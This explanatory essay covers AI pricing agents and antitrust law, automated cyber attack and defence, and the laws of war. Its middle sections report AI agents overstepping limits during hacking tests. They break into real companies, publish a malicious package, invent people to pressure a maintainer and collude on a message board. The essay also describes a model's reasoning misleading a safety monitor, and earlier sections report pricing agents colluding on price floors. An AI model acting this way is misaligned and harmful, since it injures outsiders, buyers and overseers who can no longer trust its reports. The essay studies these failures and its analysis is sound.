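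The agents wrote notes to themselves between rounds. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To find out whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran the round again. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, which makes the size of the effect less certain, but the erasure alone can't explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

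Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar game with more sellers. Between three and eight Claude agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and each agent was to maximise its own profit. In one version the agents had a private back-channel, and they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round one of them wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

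Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed each seller's price. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching alone is weaker evidence than an agreed floor, because identical sellers in fierce competition would also end up at identical prices, just above cost. Anthropic's account gives no price levels for this version, so it is hard to say how much a buyer would have lost. The messages in the back-channel version leave much less doubt about what the agents were doing. Andon Labs also found collusion through messages in its simulated vending-machine business.

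Small design choices can change the prices that pricing agents settle on. Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high when they set a price every round after reading the full history of rivals' prices. Models that read a summary of their own profits and updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds moved their prices towards the competitive level when they played against copies of themselves. When the two designs competed in one market, one agent sometimes held a high price while the other regularly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost. A shopper who saw that undercutting would probably mistake it for healthy competition.

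### Why "avoid conflict" is the wrong instruction

A price war costs sellers money but lowers prices for buyers, so an instruction to avoid conflict protects sellers when it should protect buyers. Fish and colleagues in effect tested this instruction by giving pricing agents ordinary advice about avoiding drastic price drops and an unhealthy price war. The simulated customers paid more as a result.

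Developers could easily give a pricing agent this instruction by accident. A company that trains its models to de-escalate disputes and look for outcomes that suit everyone in the conversation is probably not thinking about pricing, where the buyers are outside the conversation. Buyers need a pricing agent to set its own price, exchange no promises with rivals and keep trying to win customers.

It is harder to say what the agent should do when a rival cuts its price. Matching the cut helps buyers that day, but a rival that expects an immediate match has little reason to cut, so buyers never get the lower price. Banning all matching would be absurd because it would force a shop to stay expensive. It would be better to allow matching meant to keep customers, which is competition, and restrict matching meant to punish the rival for cutting, which enforces a truce on prices. Telling the two apart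 takes more than one day's prices.

Low prices are usually good for buyers, and a seller's lost profit is not much of an objection to a price war between agents. But some price wars help keep prices high. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, buyers got a few rounds of cheaper goods after each forced cut, and then the old price returned. A war can also leave only one seller. Suppose a household buys one item a month that normally costs $10, and a large seller charges $6 for three months until its only rival closes. The household saves $12. If the survivor then charges $13 for two years, the household loses $72. Many economists doubt that this strategy is often profitable, because new sellers may undercut the $13 price, but a new seller is unlikely to appear if the survivor is a remote town's last pharmacy.

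Sellers under pressure may also save money where buyers can't see it, such as on safety checks or ingredient quality. People who aren't buyers can lose too, such as neighbours of a factory that stops treating its waste. So an agent that looks after buyers has reason to welcome low prices if sellers achieve them by operating more efficiently, rather than by driving out the only alternative or shifting costs onto others.

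### What the law covers

Under American law, price-fixing requires an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits a "contract, combination, or conspiracy" that restrains trade, and the Justice Department applies it to software as it does to people, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (November 2026). In September, Daniel Glad, a senior official, told companies they should know what data their pricing tools use, where the outputs go, and whether the tools pool rivals' confidential information.

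Two federal appeals courts have reached opposite results on casino hotels that used the same pricing software. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case about hotels in Las Vegas. It ruled that licensing software that makes non-binding price recommendations is not a restraint of trade, at least when nobody alleges that the recommendations draw on rivals' sensitive data (reasoning summarised in Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants*). On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a case about hotels in Atlantic City. The plaintiffs say that these hotels fed current, non-public prices and occupancy figures into a common platform, knew that their competitors did the same, and followed its recommendations at a very high rate.

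Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls the Third Circuit the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss. The ruling allows the case to continue but does not find that the hotels fixed prices. The alleged pooling of confidential data may explain much of the difference between the two decisions. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues still think the Supreme Court may take up the question (*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, 2026).

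The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, goes further in regulating how a program works. RealPage admitted no liability. According to Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Settles Its Algorithmic Price Fixing Case Against RealPage*, any non-public data the company uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old, and it must remove or redesign features that limited price decreases or aligned the prices of competing users. Tenants would benefit from that last condition even if their landlords had never agreed on prices.

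Some states, including California, New York and Connecticut, have added their own rules, according to LexBlog's *2025 antitrust round up* (2026). California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, restricts "common pricing algorithms" and makes it easier for plaintiffs to start a case, as National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Risk* (2026) explains. These laws mainly concern software that competitors share. It is unclear whether two shops that separately ask the same language model for a price are sharing an algorithm in this sense.

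Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits firms from restricting competition through agreements or looser coordination ("concerted practices"). In the 2016 Eturas case, the EU's Court of Justice held that travel agencies could be presumed to have joined in a cap on discounts if they knew of a message announcing it on their shared booking system and did not distance themselves from it. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is liable for its pricing algorithm much as it is for an employee. A firm may still watch its rivals' public prices and adapt to them. Clark and Ershov wrote in June 2023 that adopting pricing software unilaterally would not break the competition laws of most jurisdictions.

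If sellers' agents agreed on price floors in a private channel, as Anthropic's did, prosecutors would have the messages as evidence. American courts might still have to decide whether an agreement that no employee knew about counts as the companies' own. Glad, quoted by Fish and colleagues, says that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Antitrust law is much harder to apply when the agents have only a public listings board, or when neighbouring petrol stations use separate programs that learn to match every price cut. Duane Morris' *RealPage settlement shows DOJ not treating algorithmic pricing as inherently illegal* notes that the theory that independent use of pricing software is a conspiracy has not taken hold. Buyers may pay the same high price in all these cases, but they probably have no claim where there was no agreement.

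Lawmakers have a decent reason for leaving this gap. A station owner who matches the price across the road has done nothing wrong, and a court that punished her would have to tell her what to charge instead. Software gives regulators another option, because they can examine in advance how a program responds to a price cut. Some economists have proposed banning particular pricing rules, such as those that punish a rival for cutting its price, and having regulators test for them.

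Warning pricing agents in their prompts is cheaper than other remedies but seems to work less well. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three remedies on agents built on DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' payoffs brought prices close to that level under the prompt that had produced the highest prices. Adding a new seller that priced at random had the largest effect. Deducting damages requires a law that makes the sellers liable. New competition doesn't depend on such a law, but it can't be counted on in small markets, such as petrol stations in a small town.

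## Who gets hurt when cyber attack and defence are automated?

In a fight over computer networks, people can lose a hospital appointment or their personal records without having dealt with either side, whereas a driver who overpays for petrol at least chose to buy from one of the rival stations. Attackers and defenders both work on machines and connections that other people own and use, and they often don't know who those people are.

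Attackers usually work through hijacked machines, such as a PC in a dentist's office, so the address a defender sees tends to belong to someone else. Innocent and guilty customers also share services. One internet address can serve hundreds of websites, so a defender who blocks it to stop a fraudulent shop also blocks the other sites that use it, such as those of a bakery and a parish council.

A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, is even harder to confine. Its author chooses where to release it, but it then spreads to any machine it can reach that has the weakness it exploits. Careful authors can limit the damage. Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, infected many computers elsewhere but sabotaged only its target.

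### Welchia, No-IP and NotPetya

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster infected hundreds of thousands of Windows computers. A week later somebody released another worm, Welchia, which entered through the same vulnerability, deleted Blaster, and tried to download and install Microsoft's patch. It was programmed to delete itself the following year. Welchia was in effect an automated defender that ran on other people's computers without their permission.

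Each copy of Welchia searched for more machines to clean, and together the searches clogged networks. Welchia disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network, and in September it knocked out the State Department's system for checking visa applicants for several hours. The passengers and visa applicants may not have owned an infected computer, or any computer. One copy's searches would have been only a minor nuisance, so an author who tested Welchia on a few machines could easily have thought it harmless.

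In June 2014 Microsoft tried to disrupt two families of malware whose operators used No-IP, a service that gives a fixed name to a home or office connection whose address keeps changing. A federal court in Nevada let Microsoft take control of 22 of No-IP's domains before No-IP could respond. Microsoft meant to block about 18,000 malicious names and let all other traffic through, but its filter failed, and many legitimate users lost their connections to security cameras, home servers and small-business sites. No-IP said 1.8 million customers were affected. Microsoft blamed a technical error, returned the domains within days, and accepted in a settlement that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals.

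NotPetya did far more damage than either of these. It began on 27 June 2017 with a hijacked update to an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used. It looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom did not restore the files. Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine had the program too, and NotPetya spread from those offices through their internal networks to the rest of the world. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, FedEx about $400 million and the drug maker Merck about $870 million. A White House estimate put the total at more than $10 billion. In Pennsylvania, the Heritage Valley hospitals went about a week without their computer systems for surgery, radiology and cardiology.

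The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. The attackers may not have expected it to spread so far, since it also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. Some victims had to fight for compensation. Merck had to sue its insurers, who refused to pay on the ground that the attack was an act of war. A patient in Pennsylvania whose hospital postponed their operation had, in practice, nobody to claim from.

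### What a defence agent may do

Automated defence ranges from raising an alarm to changing a stranger's computer. The risk to outsiders generally rises from the top of this table to the bottom.

| Action | Where it takes effect | How an outsider can lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find and repair a weakness | The defender's own systems | A faulty repair stops a service that outsiders use |
| Block a connection | The edge of the defender's network | A genuine customer cannot get through |
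| Isolate a machine or lock an account | The defender's own systems | People who depend on that machine lose its service |
| Have an address or domain cut off | A provider that many people share | Everyone behind the same address or domain goes offline |
| Enter or alter an attacking machine | A computer that probably belongs to another victim | The owner loses data or equipment that the defender knew nothing about |

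Commercial security products already perform much of the work in the first three rows without waiting for a person. Microsoft's Defender, for example, can cut an infected device off from the network and disable a stolen account. Private firms mostly can't do what is in the last row, because American and British law forbids entering someone else's computer without permission, even to disinfect it. States have slightly more legal freedom under the law of countermeasures, and police can ask a court for authorisation. In April 2021 the FBI got a warrant to remove malicious code from hundreds of American servers without first asking their owners. It changed nothing else on the servers, so the operation was much narrower than Welchia's.

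The risk to third parties rises as a defending agent acts further outside its own network, because it has less information about the computers it affects. A hospital's agent can look up which of the hospital's computers runs the blood bank, but it has no such list for the network that seems to be attacking it. Mistakes outside the hospital are also harder to find and undo. If the agent isolates the wrong computer inside the hospital, a nurse will phone the help desk within minutes, but if it wipes a distant dentist's disk, the dentist won't know whom to contact.

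Mistakes are common even with a good detector, because most traffic is innocent. Suppose an agent checks a million connections a day, of which 100 are attacks. It catches 99 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the rest. It stops 99 attacks and about 1,000 innocent connections, so about ten in eleven of its actions affect an innocent party. This error rate is tolerable if the agent only blocks connections for ten minutes, but an agent that wiped the machine at the other end would ruin about 1,000 innocent computers a day.

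A defender that acts only on systems whose owners have agreed can still harm outsiders. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. The harm came from making the same change everywhere at once, not from a bad decision about a target, so a defender that repairs its systems automatically should start with a few of them.

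### Fast at home, slow abroad

The argument for letting defence agents act alone is that people are too slow. NotPetya could cripple a large company's network in minutes, and an analyst who has to read an alert, phone a manager and get approval will usually be too late. OpenAI has argued that capable models could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them "at machine speed" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Delay can also hurt outsiders. A company that had contained NotPetya in its Ukrainian office would have protected its customers in other countries.

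Nearly all of the argument for speed supports fast action on the defender's own systems, such as repairing a weakness, blocking a connection or isolating a machine. Speed is a weaker reason to act on other people's systems, but it still has some force. When thousands of hijacked computers flood a hospital with traffic, they can fill its internet line before the traffic reaches the hospital's own filters. Even then, the hospital's internet provider can filter the traffic upstream without anyone entering the hijacked machines.

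An agent should get a person's approval before acting outside its own network, mainly because the address behind an attack is poor evidence of who is responsible. If two companies' agents each treat the other's hijacked machines as hostile, they could also escalate faster than anyone could work out that a third party had attacked both. But approval doesn't always protect bystanders. In the No-IP case, Microsoft's lawyers and a federal judge approved the seizure, and it still cut off many innocent people, because the judge had heard only one side and nobody had made sure the filter could handle the load. A tired analyst who clicks "approve" 200 times a night would do worse. Approval is useful only when the person has the information and time to find out who else uses the machine or domain.

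### Tests that spilled over

In the summer of 2026, AI developers and a government institute disclosed that models being tested for hacking skills had attacked real organisations outside the tests. Although these incidents were not fights between agents (Anthropic's experiment with rival coding agents is closer to that), they are the best evidence so far on whether a capable agent can tell its target's machines from a stranger's.

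Many of the tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models left such an exercise and broke into other people's systems. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. All four exercises came from Irregular, an outside testing company.

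The effects on outsiders varied. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library most Python programmers install code from. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded the email addresses of the company's users, read chat histories and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into one neighbouring system, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took over another organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

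OpenAI's case involved far more agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave one another messages, got on to the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for help with a hacking test called ExploitGym, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's internal systems. Many already had the text they were supposed to find, but thought the automated grader would also check how they had got it. It didn't, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

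The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

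Meta said in August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service during a test by Irregular, again after a configuration error (ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026)). The model also changed the company's internal systems, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. In September *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

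### Why the agents did not spare outsiders

Mythos 5 treated almost everything it found online as part of the exercise. To test whether the signs of real systems were too subtle to notice, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time. The copies classified 79 per cent of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly identified such a result as real only three times, or about 1 per cent of the time. At one point it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would not be okay, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. When the security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters.

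Clearer signs that the systems were real changed what the model wrote more than what it did. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan and added such signs. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the systems might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead with the plan about 45 per cent of the time with or without the added signs. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route.

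The internal research model did investigate at length, but it reached the wrong conclusion. Its practice machine had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the internet while looking for it. It ran tests, decided that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet, and assumed that the machines near its old target belonged to other contestants. Even if that had been true, it had no permission to break into other contestants' machines. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but this was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

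Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew the company was real but assumed the company had agreed to take part. When Anthropic interrupted replays of the attack to question the model, it said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real and 75 per cent of the time that it had permission to be there. It based the claim of permission on being able to reach the site and on the matching name. When Anthropic asked who had granted permission, the model conceded every time that it had none. Adding proof that the company was real barely affected the attack, but a notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate of any further contact from about 69 to 23 per cent. Most of the remaining contact involved reading rather than changing anything.

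None of the prompts in Anthropic's four cases listed the machines that were part of the exercise, so the agents had to work out the boundary themselves, and they set it broadly. In each case, an agent that asked who had given it permission to touch a particular machine would have had reason to stop, even if it had not settled whether the internet was real.

Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack knew they had crossed a boundary, so a clear boundary would not have been enough to stop them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents often recognised the attack as out of scope and sometimes questioned its ethics, but this rarely limited what they did. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but "task impossible, peers doing it". Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents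 active on the message board while the attack was spreading soon joined in. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to harm real infrastructure until another agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation.

A few agents refused. One withdrew because the others' activity was "clearly unethical". Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would manipulate a real person, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. That agent had been more willing to break into a company's servers than to send one misleading email. Perhaps a named person is easier to recognise as an outsider than a server is.

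Most of these agents had a task they could not finish and no easy way to stop. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command to quit did not work. It tried seven more times before the session ended. Anthropic later replayed the research model's case with a working way to quit and a promise of no penalty, and the model quit every time within four turns of its target disappearing. Some of AISI's agents, though, misbehaved even in runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks do not fully explain the behaviour.

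Reminders also lose their effect over time. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if the reminder came three turns earlier. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so one sentence about third parties at the start would probably not have protected them by the end.

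### What remains disputed

Researchers disagree about whether the models believed they were in a simulation. In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic treated the cases as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated. By September it had withdrawn that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27 per cent of the time when Anthropic told it that no operator would read the answer, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. Readings of the model's internal activity weakly suggested unspoken doubts, but Anthropic calls those results inconclusive. AISI also reports mixed evidence. If the models made an honest mistake, clearer labels on real systems should help, but a model that is looking for reasons to continue will explain away many of those labels.

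Some observers object to calling these agents "rogue". They argue that an agent told to hack into something may well hack into real systems along the way, according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Out-Law points out that AISI had not told its agents what they must not do on the internet. These are fair replies to the idea that the agents had acquired goals of their own, and Anthropic also found no goals beyond the assigned task. But they are a poor excuse for the behaviour, because an agent assigned to test one system should not need a list of all the others to leave alone. Out-Law also mentions a suspicion that the disclosures were a publicity stunt. That seems unlikely, since companies admitted to break-ins at other firms and Anthropic replaced a mild explanation with a more damaging one.

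It is also unclear how much blame belongs to faulty isolation and how much to the agent. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned, but says that Claude should behave properly when isolation fails. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asks for federal testing standards. Better isolation would protect outsiders from tests, but not from an agent that defends a hospital or a bank, which needs an internet connection to do its job.

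The public record is also incomplete. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the independent investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the earlier warning signs in training. OpenAI says one of its teams had seen agents using unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. Its security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began, although it says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. Staff must now pause an agent's activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and OpenAI plans to make shutdown fully automatic in the worst cases. These measures protect outsiders by quickly stopping the developer's own agents.

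Nobody knows how often agents would do such things in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake, so a simulated test cannot easily show what the same model would do to a real company. In the real incident, Mythos 5's reasoning also convinced one of Anthropic's automated monitors that nothing was real, so the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half.

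## What do the laws of war require toward civilians, and does it carry over to software?

States have written detailed rules for how armies must distinguish civilians from enemies. The main text is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and mainly covers wars between states. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions still bind those countries as customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as binding.

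### The rules

Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, the parties to a war must always distinguish civilians from fighters and civilian property from military objectives, and they may direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as those with a weapon that cannot be aimed at a military objective or whose effects cannot be limited. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time.

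Article 50 requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat them as one. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for things that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, but not for military equipment such as an army radio mast.

Proportionality limits attacks even on legitimate targets. Articles 51 and 57 forbid an attack if the expected incidental civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The treaty gives no formula for weighing the harm against the advantage.

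Article 57 also requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that keep incidental harm to a minimum, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that puts civilians in least danger. They must also warn civilians when circumstances allow. Article 58 requires the side under attack, as far as feasible, to move civilians away from military objectives and keep those objectives out of crowded areas. Article 38 forbids misuse of the red cross, the red crescent and other protective signs.

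Applying any of these rules takes some fact-finding and some judgement, in very different proportions.

| Rule | Articles | Facts to find | Judgement to make |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinction | 48, 51, 52 | What the target is, who uses it and for what | Whether disabling it brings a definite military advantage |
| Doubt rule | 50, 52 | What remains unclear after checking | How much doubt is enough to hold fire |
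| Proportionality | 51, 57 | How much civilian harm the attack will probably cause | Whether that harm is excessive for the advantage |
| Precautions in attack | 57 | Which other targets, weapons and times are available, and the harm from each | What is feasible under pressure |
| Precautions against attack | 58 | Where military and civilian things sit close together | How far it is feasible to separate them |
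| Protected emblems | 38 | Whether a sign is a protected one and its user is entitled to it | Almost none |

Suppose an army wants to disable its enemy's supply-tracking system, which runs in a commercial data centre with 200 servers. Software could probably find the servers that run the system faster than a person could, and estimate how many clinics and payroll offices would lose service. But more data would not settle whether delaying the enemy's ammunition by two days is worth that loss, and two careful officers with the same estimates could disagree. Schmitt (2022), in *International Humanitarian Law and the Conduct of Cyber Hostilities*, calls proportionality highly subjective because it compares military advantage with civilian harm, which have no common unit.

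### When does hacking count as an attack?

Many of these rules apply only to "attacks", which Article 49 defines as acts of violence against the adversary. That definition works well for bombs, but states disagree about how it applies to computers.

States disagree about which cyber operations count as attacks under the laws of war. Malware could take a civilian television station off the air by making the transmitter overheat and burn, or by wiping the station's software so that engineers have to reinstall it. A flood of traffic could also block the broadcasts for two days and then stop. Everyone agrees that burning the transmitter is an attack, because it does physical damage. According to Schmitt, Israel would not count the wiped software or the flood, since it holds that loss of function alone is not enough. France would count the wiped software, because the station has to act to restore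 service, but probably not the flood. Germany requires only harmful effects on communication or information systems, which seems broad enough to cover all three.

On the narrow view, an army could block the station without weighing the effect on civilians. Schmitt expects states to abandon this view as their own societies come to depend more on networks. He proposes that until then they adopt a policy stricter than the law clearly requires. They would leave essential civilian services alone and forgo any cyber operation whose harm to civilians was excessive compared with its benefit, even one that did not count as an attack.

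States also disagree about whether data is an "object". If it isn't, the ban on attacking civilian objects does not protect it. Israel holds that data is not an object, which is also the majority view in the Tallinn Manual, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations. Yet burning a town's paper land records would plainly violate the ban, and it is hard to see why deleting the electronic copy should be different. One argument against fully protecting data is that it would outlaw much online wartime propaganda, and armies have long regarded propaganda as legitimate. France protects content, such as records, but when someone tampers with the data that makes a system run, it judges the act by its effect on the equipment.

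These disputes matter less for hospitals. D'Cunha and Vignati, advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), point out that parties to a war must "respect and protect" medical services, which requires more than not attacking them. Deleting or encrypting patient records violates that duty whether or not data is an object. In July 2026, the ICRC was still urging states at the United Nations to reach a shared understanding on other civilian data, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*.

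### Shared cables and servers

Distinction is easiest to apply when military and civilian objects are separate, but on the internet they seldom are. Under the prevailing interpretation, even slight military use of an object makes it a military objective, or at least the parts that are hard to separate from the rest. Submarine cables carry more than 95 per cent of international data, including some military data. Schmitt concludes that the cables are lawful targets. An arbitration panel reached the same conclusion in 1923 about a British-owned telegraph cable that the United States had cut during its war with Spain.

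Proportionality does little to protect the cable's civilian users because it covers deaths, injuries and damage to objects. Cutting a cable may cause none of these, even if it stops a country's banks and phones for a month. Schmitt suggests that states could require a minimum level of military use before a shared object becomes a target.

Sometimes the military part of a data centre can be separated from the rest. An army that can identify the servers holding the supply-tracking system must not treat the whole data centre as one target. Attackers with better tools therefore have stricter obligations, because one that can hit a single server cannot justify hitting 200. Article 58 also requires the defending side, where feasible, to keep military systems out of commercial data centres.

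Similarly, the dentist's hijacked PC could become a military objective if an enemy uses it to attack a military network. An army might then be allowed to disable the machine, but it would still have to take precautions to protect the patient records on it.

### Limits fixed in advance

People can do much of this work before releasing a program, as they did with Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. Its sabotage code ran only where it found particular Siemens control software connected to equipment that matched the Iranian plant, and the worm was set to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. People had already chosen the target, so the program only had to check whether it was in the right place. The operation took place outside an armed conflict, so the Protocol did not govern it, but some lawyers think it would have met the Protocol's requirements of distinction and proportionality.

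Such limits describe a target by its features, which other machines can share. Stuxnet was fairly safe in this respect because few factories used that combination of equipment. A worm that looked only for the Siemens software would have sabotaged ordinary factories.

The judgement behind the limits can also go out of date. Article 52 requires a military advantage at the time of the attack, but a program released in January may not act until June. If the plant had switched to civilian work in the meantime and kept the same machines, the program's check would still have succeeded. A program can also cause harm that its checks don't cover. Companies had to remove Stuxnet from computers it never sabotaged, and other attackers later used one of the Windows flaws it had made public.

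Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if circumstances change. Schmitt thinks this duty will generally be meaningless in cyber operations because the effect is almost instant. That is true of a single command, but Stuxnet spread for months, and the Claude models that broke into real companies during tests ran for many hours. Operations this long can be stopped if somebody is watching and can still reach the program. A worm inside a network with no internet connection may be beyond its makers' control.

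Limits like Stuxnet's are also easier to set for a fixed program than for an agent that plans its own steps. Stuxnet could not choose to go through another company's server to reach the centrifuges. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they broke into Hugging Face for help with a test. An agent therefore needs limits on the machines it may use along the way, as well as a description of the final target.

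### Due diligence

Since nobody can foresee everything a program will do, some international lawyers argue that states owe *due diligence* for autonomous cyber capabilities, meaning programs that carry out operations without real-time human control. Under this duty, a state must make a serious effort to prevent unlawful harm, and a greater effort where the risk is greater, but it does not have to guarantee the result. The lawyers derive the duty from the general obligation to respect the laws of war and ensure that others do, from the precautions in Articles 57 and 58, and from Article 36, which requires a legal review of new weapons.

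Before release, a commander would have to confirm the target and map the civilian networks around it. Programmers would build in a time limit, a way for a person to take over, and an instruction to abort in case of doubt. A state that supplied the program to an ally would have to watch how the ally used it. On this view, a person may leave the program unsupervised only in rare cases, such as an attack on a known military system that is not connected to civilian ones and is unlikely to change. A program that learns while it runs, or that strikes back at an unforeseen attack, would need human supervision throughout.

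States have not publicly reported using such programs in war, so there is little practice to test these requirements against. Their weak point is the word "feasible", because Schmitt expects armed forces to decide that human control is infeasible once fights become too fast for people to follow. He says that those who insist on it are "waging a losing battle". His prediction may well be right, but it doesn't show that every fast counterstrike is lawful, because an army that cannot supervise a counterstrike can often block the hostile traffic instead.

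An honest mistake does not necessarily break the law. Many lawyers judge a commander by what a reasonable person would have done with the information available at the time. But if a state's autonomous system gets into an escalating exchange with another state's system, the state would find it increasingly hard to claim that it could not have foreseen this. Many states are developing such systems, so a reasonable state would test its own against a rival's likely behaviour before using it.

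### An agent that poses as the Red Cross

*Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Lieber Institute, 2025) describes how purely defensive software could break the laws of war without anyone intending it, even though such software looks much safer than software that strikes back. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, wrote it with Adriaan Wiese, who runs a defence technology firm.

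Their hypothetical agent defends a military network and learns by trial and error, earning a reward when it reduces successful attacks. It can set up decoys, which are a normal defensive tool and lawful in themselves. From past data or the internet, it learns that attackers tend to leave Red Cross systems alone, so it makes its own network look like a Red Cross system.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the network suffers ten break-ins a month. Ordinary decoys reduce them to six, and a false Red Cross identity reduces them to two because law-abiding attackers stay away. An agent that scores only break-ins will choose the false identity, since its score leaves out the harm to the real Red Cross, which could be large. If 300 military servers imitate 100 genuine Red Cross ones, only one in four servers that look protected really is, and attackers have good reason to stop trusting any of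 them.

Kwik and Wiese conclude that the agent's operators would probably violate Article 38 even if they didn't know what it was doing, because the ban on misusing protected signs does not depend on intent. It also wouldn't matter whether the trick had fooled a person or another AI system. The ban on *perfidy* in Article 37 is narrower. It covers killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by betraying their trust in a legal protection, so it would seldom apply to pure defence. For the same reason, Kwik and Wiese think the agent could probably pose as an ordinary civilian network without breaking the law.

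The law is less clear about what counts as a protected sign online. A red cross on a web page is an easy case, but lawyers disagree about whether domain names, internet addresses and file metadata count. An agent could therefore impersonate the Red Cross without displaying its emblem.

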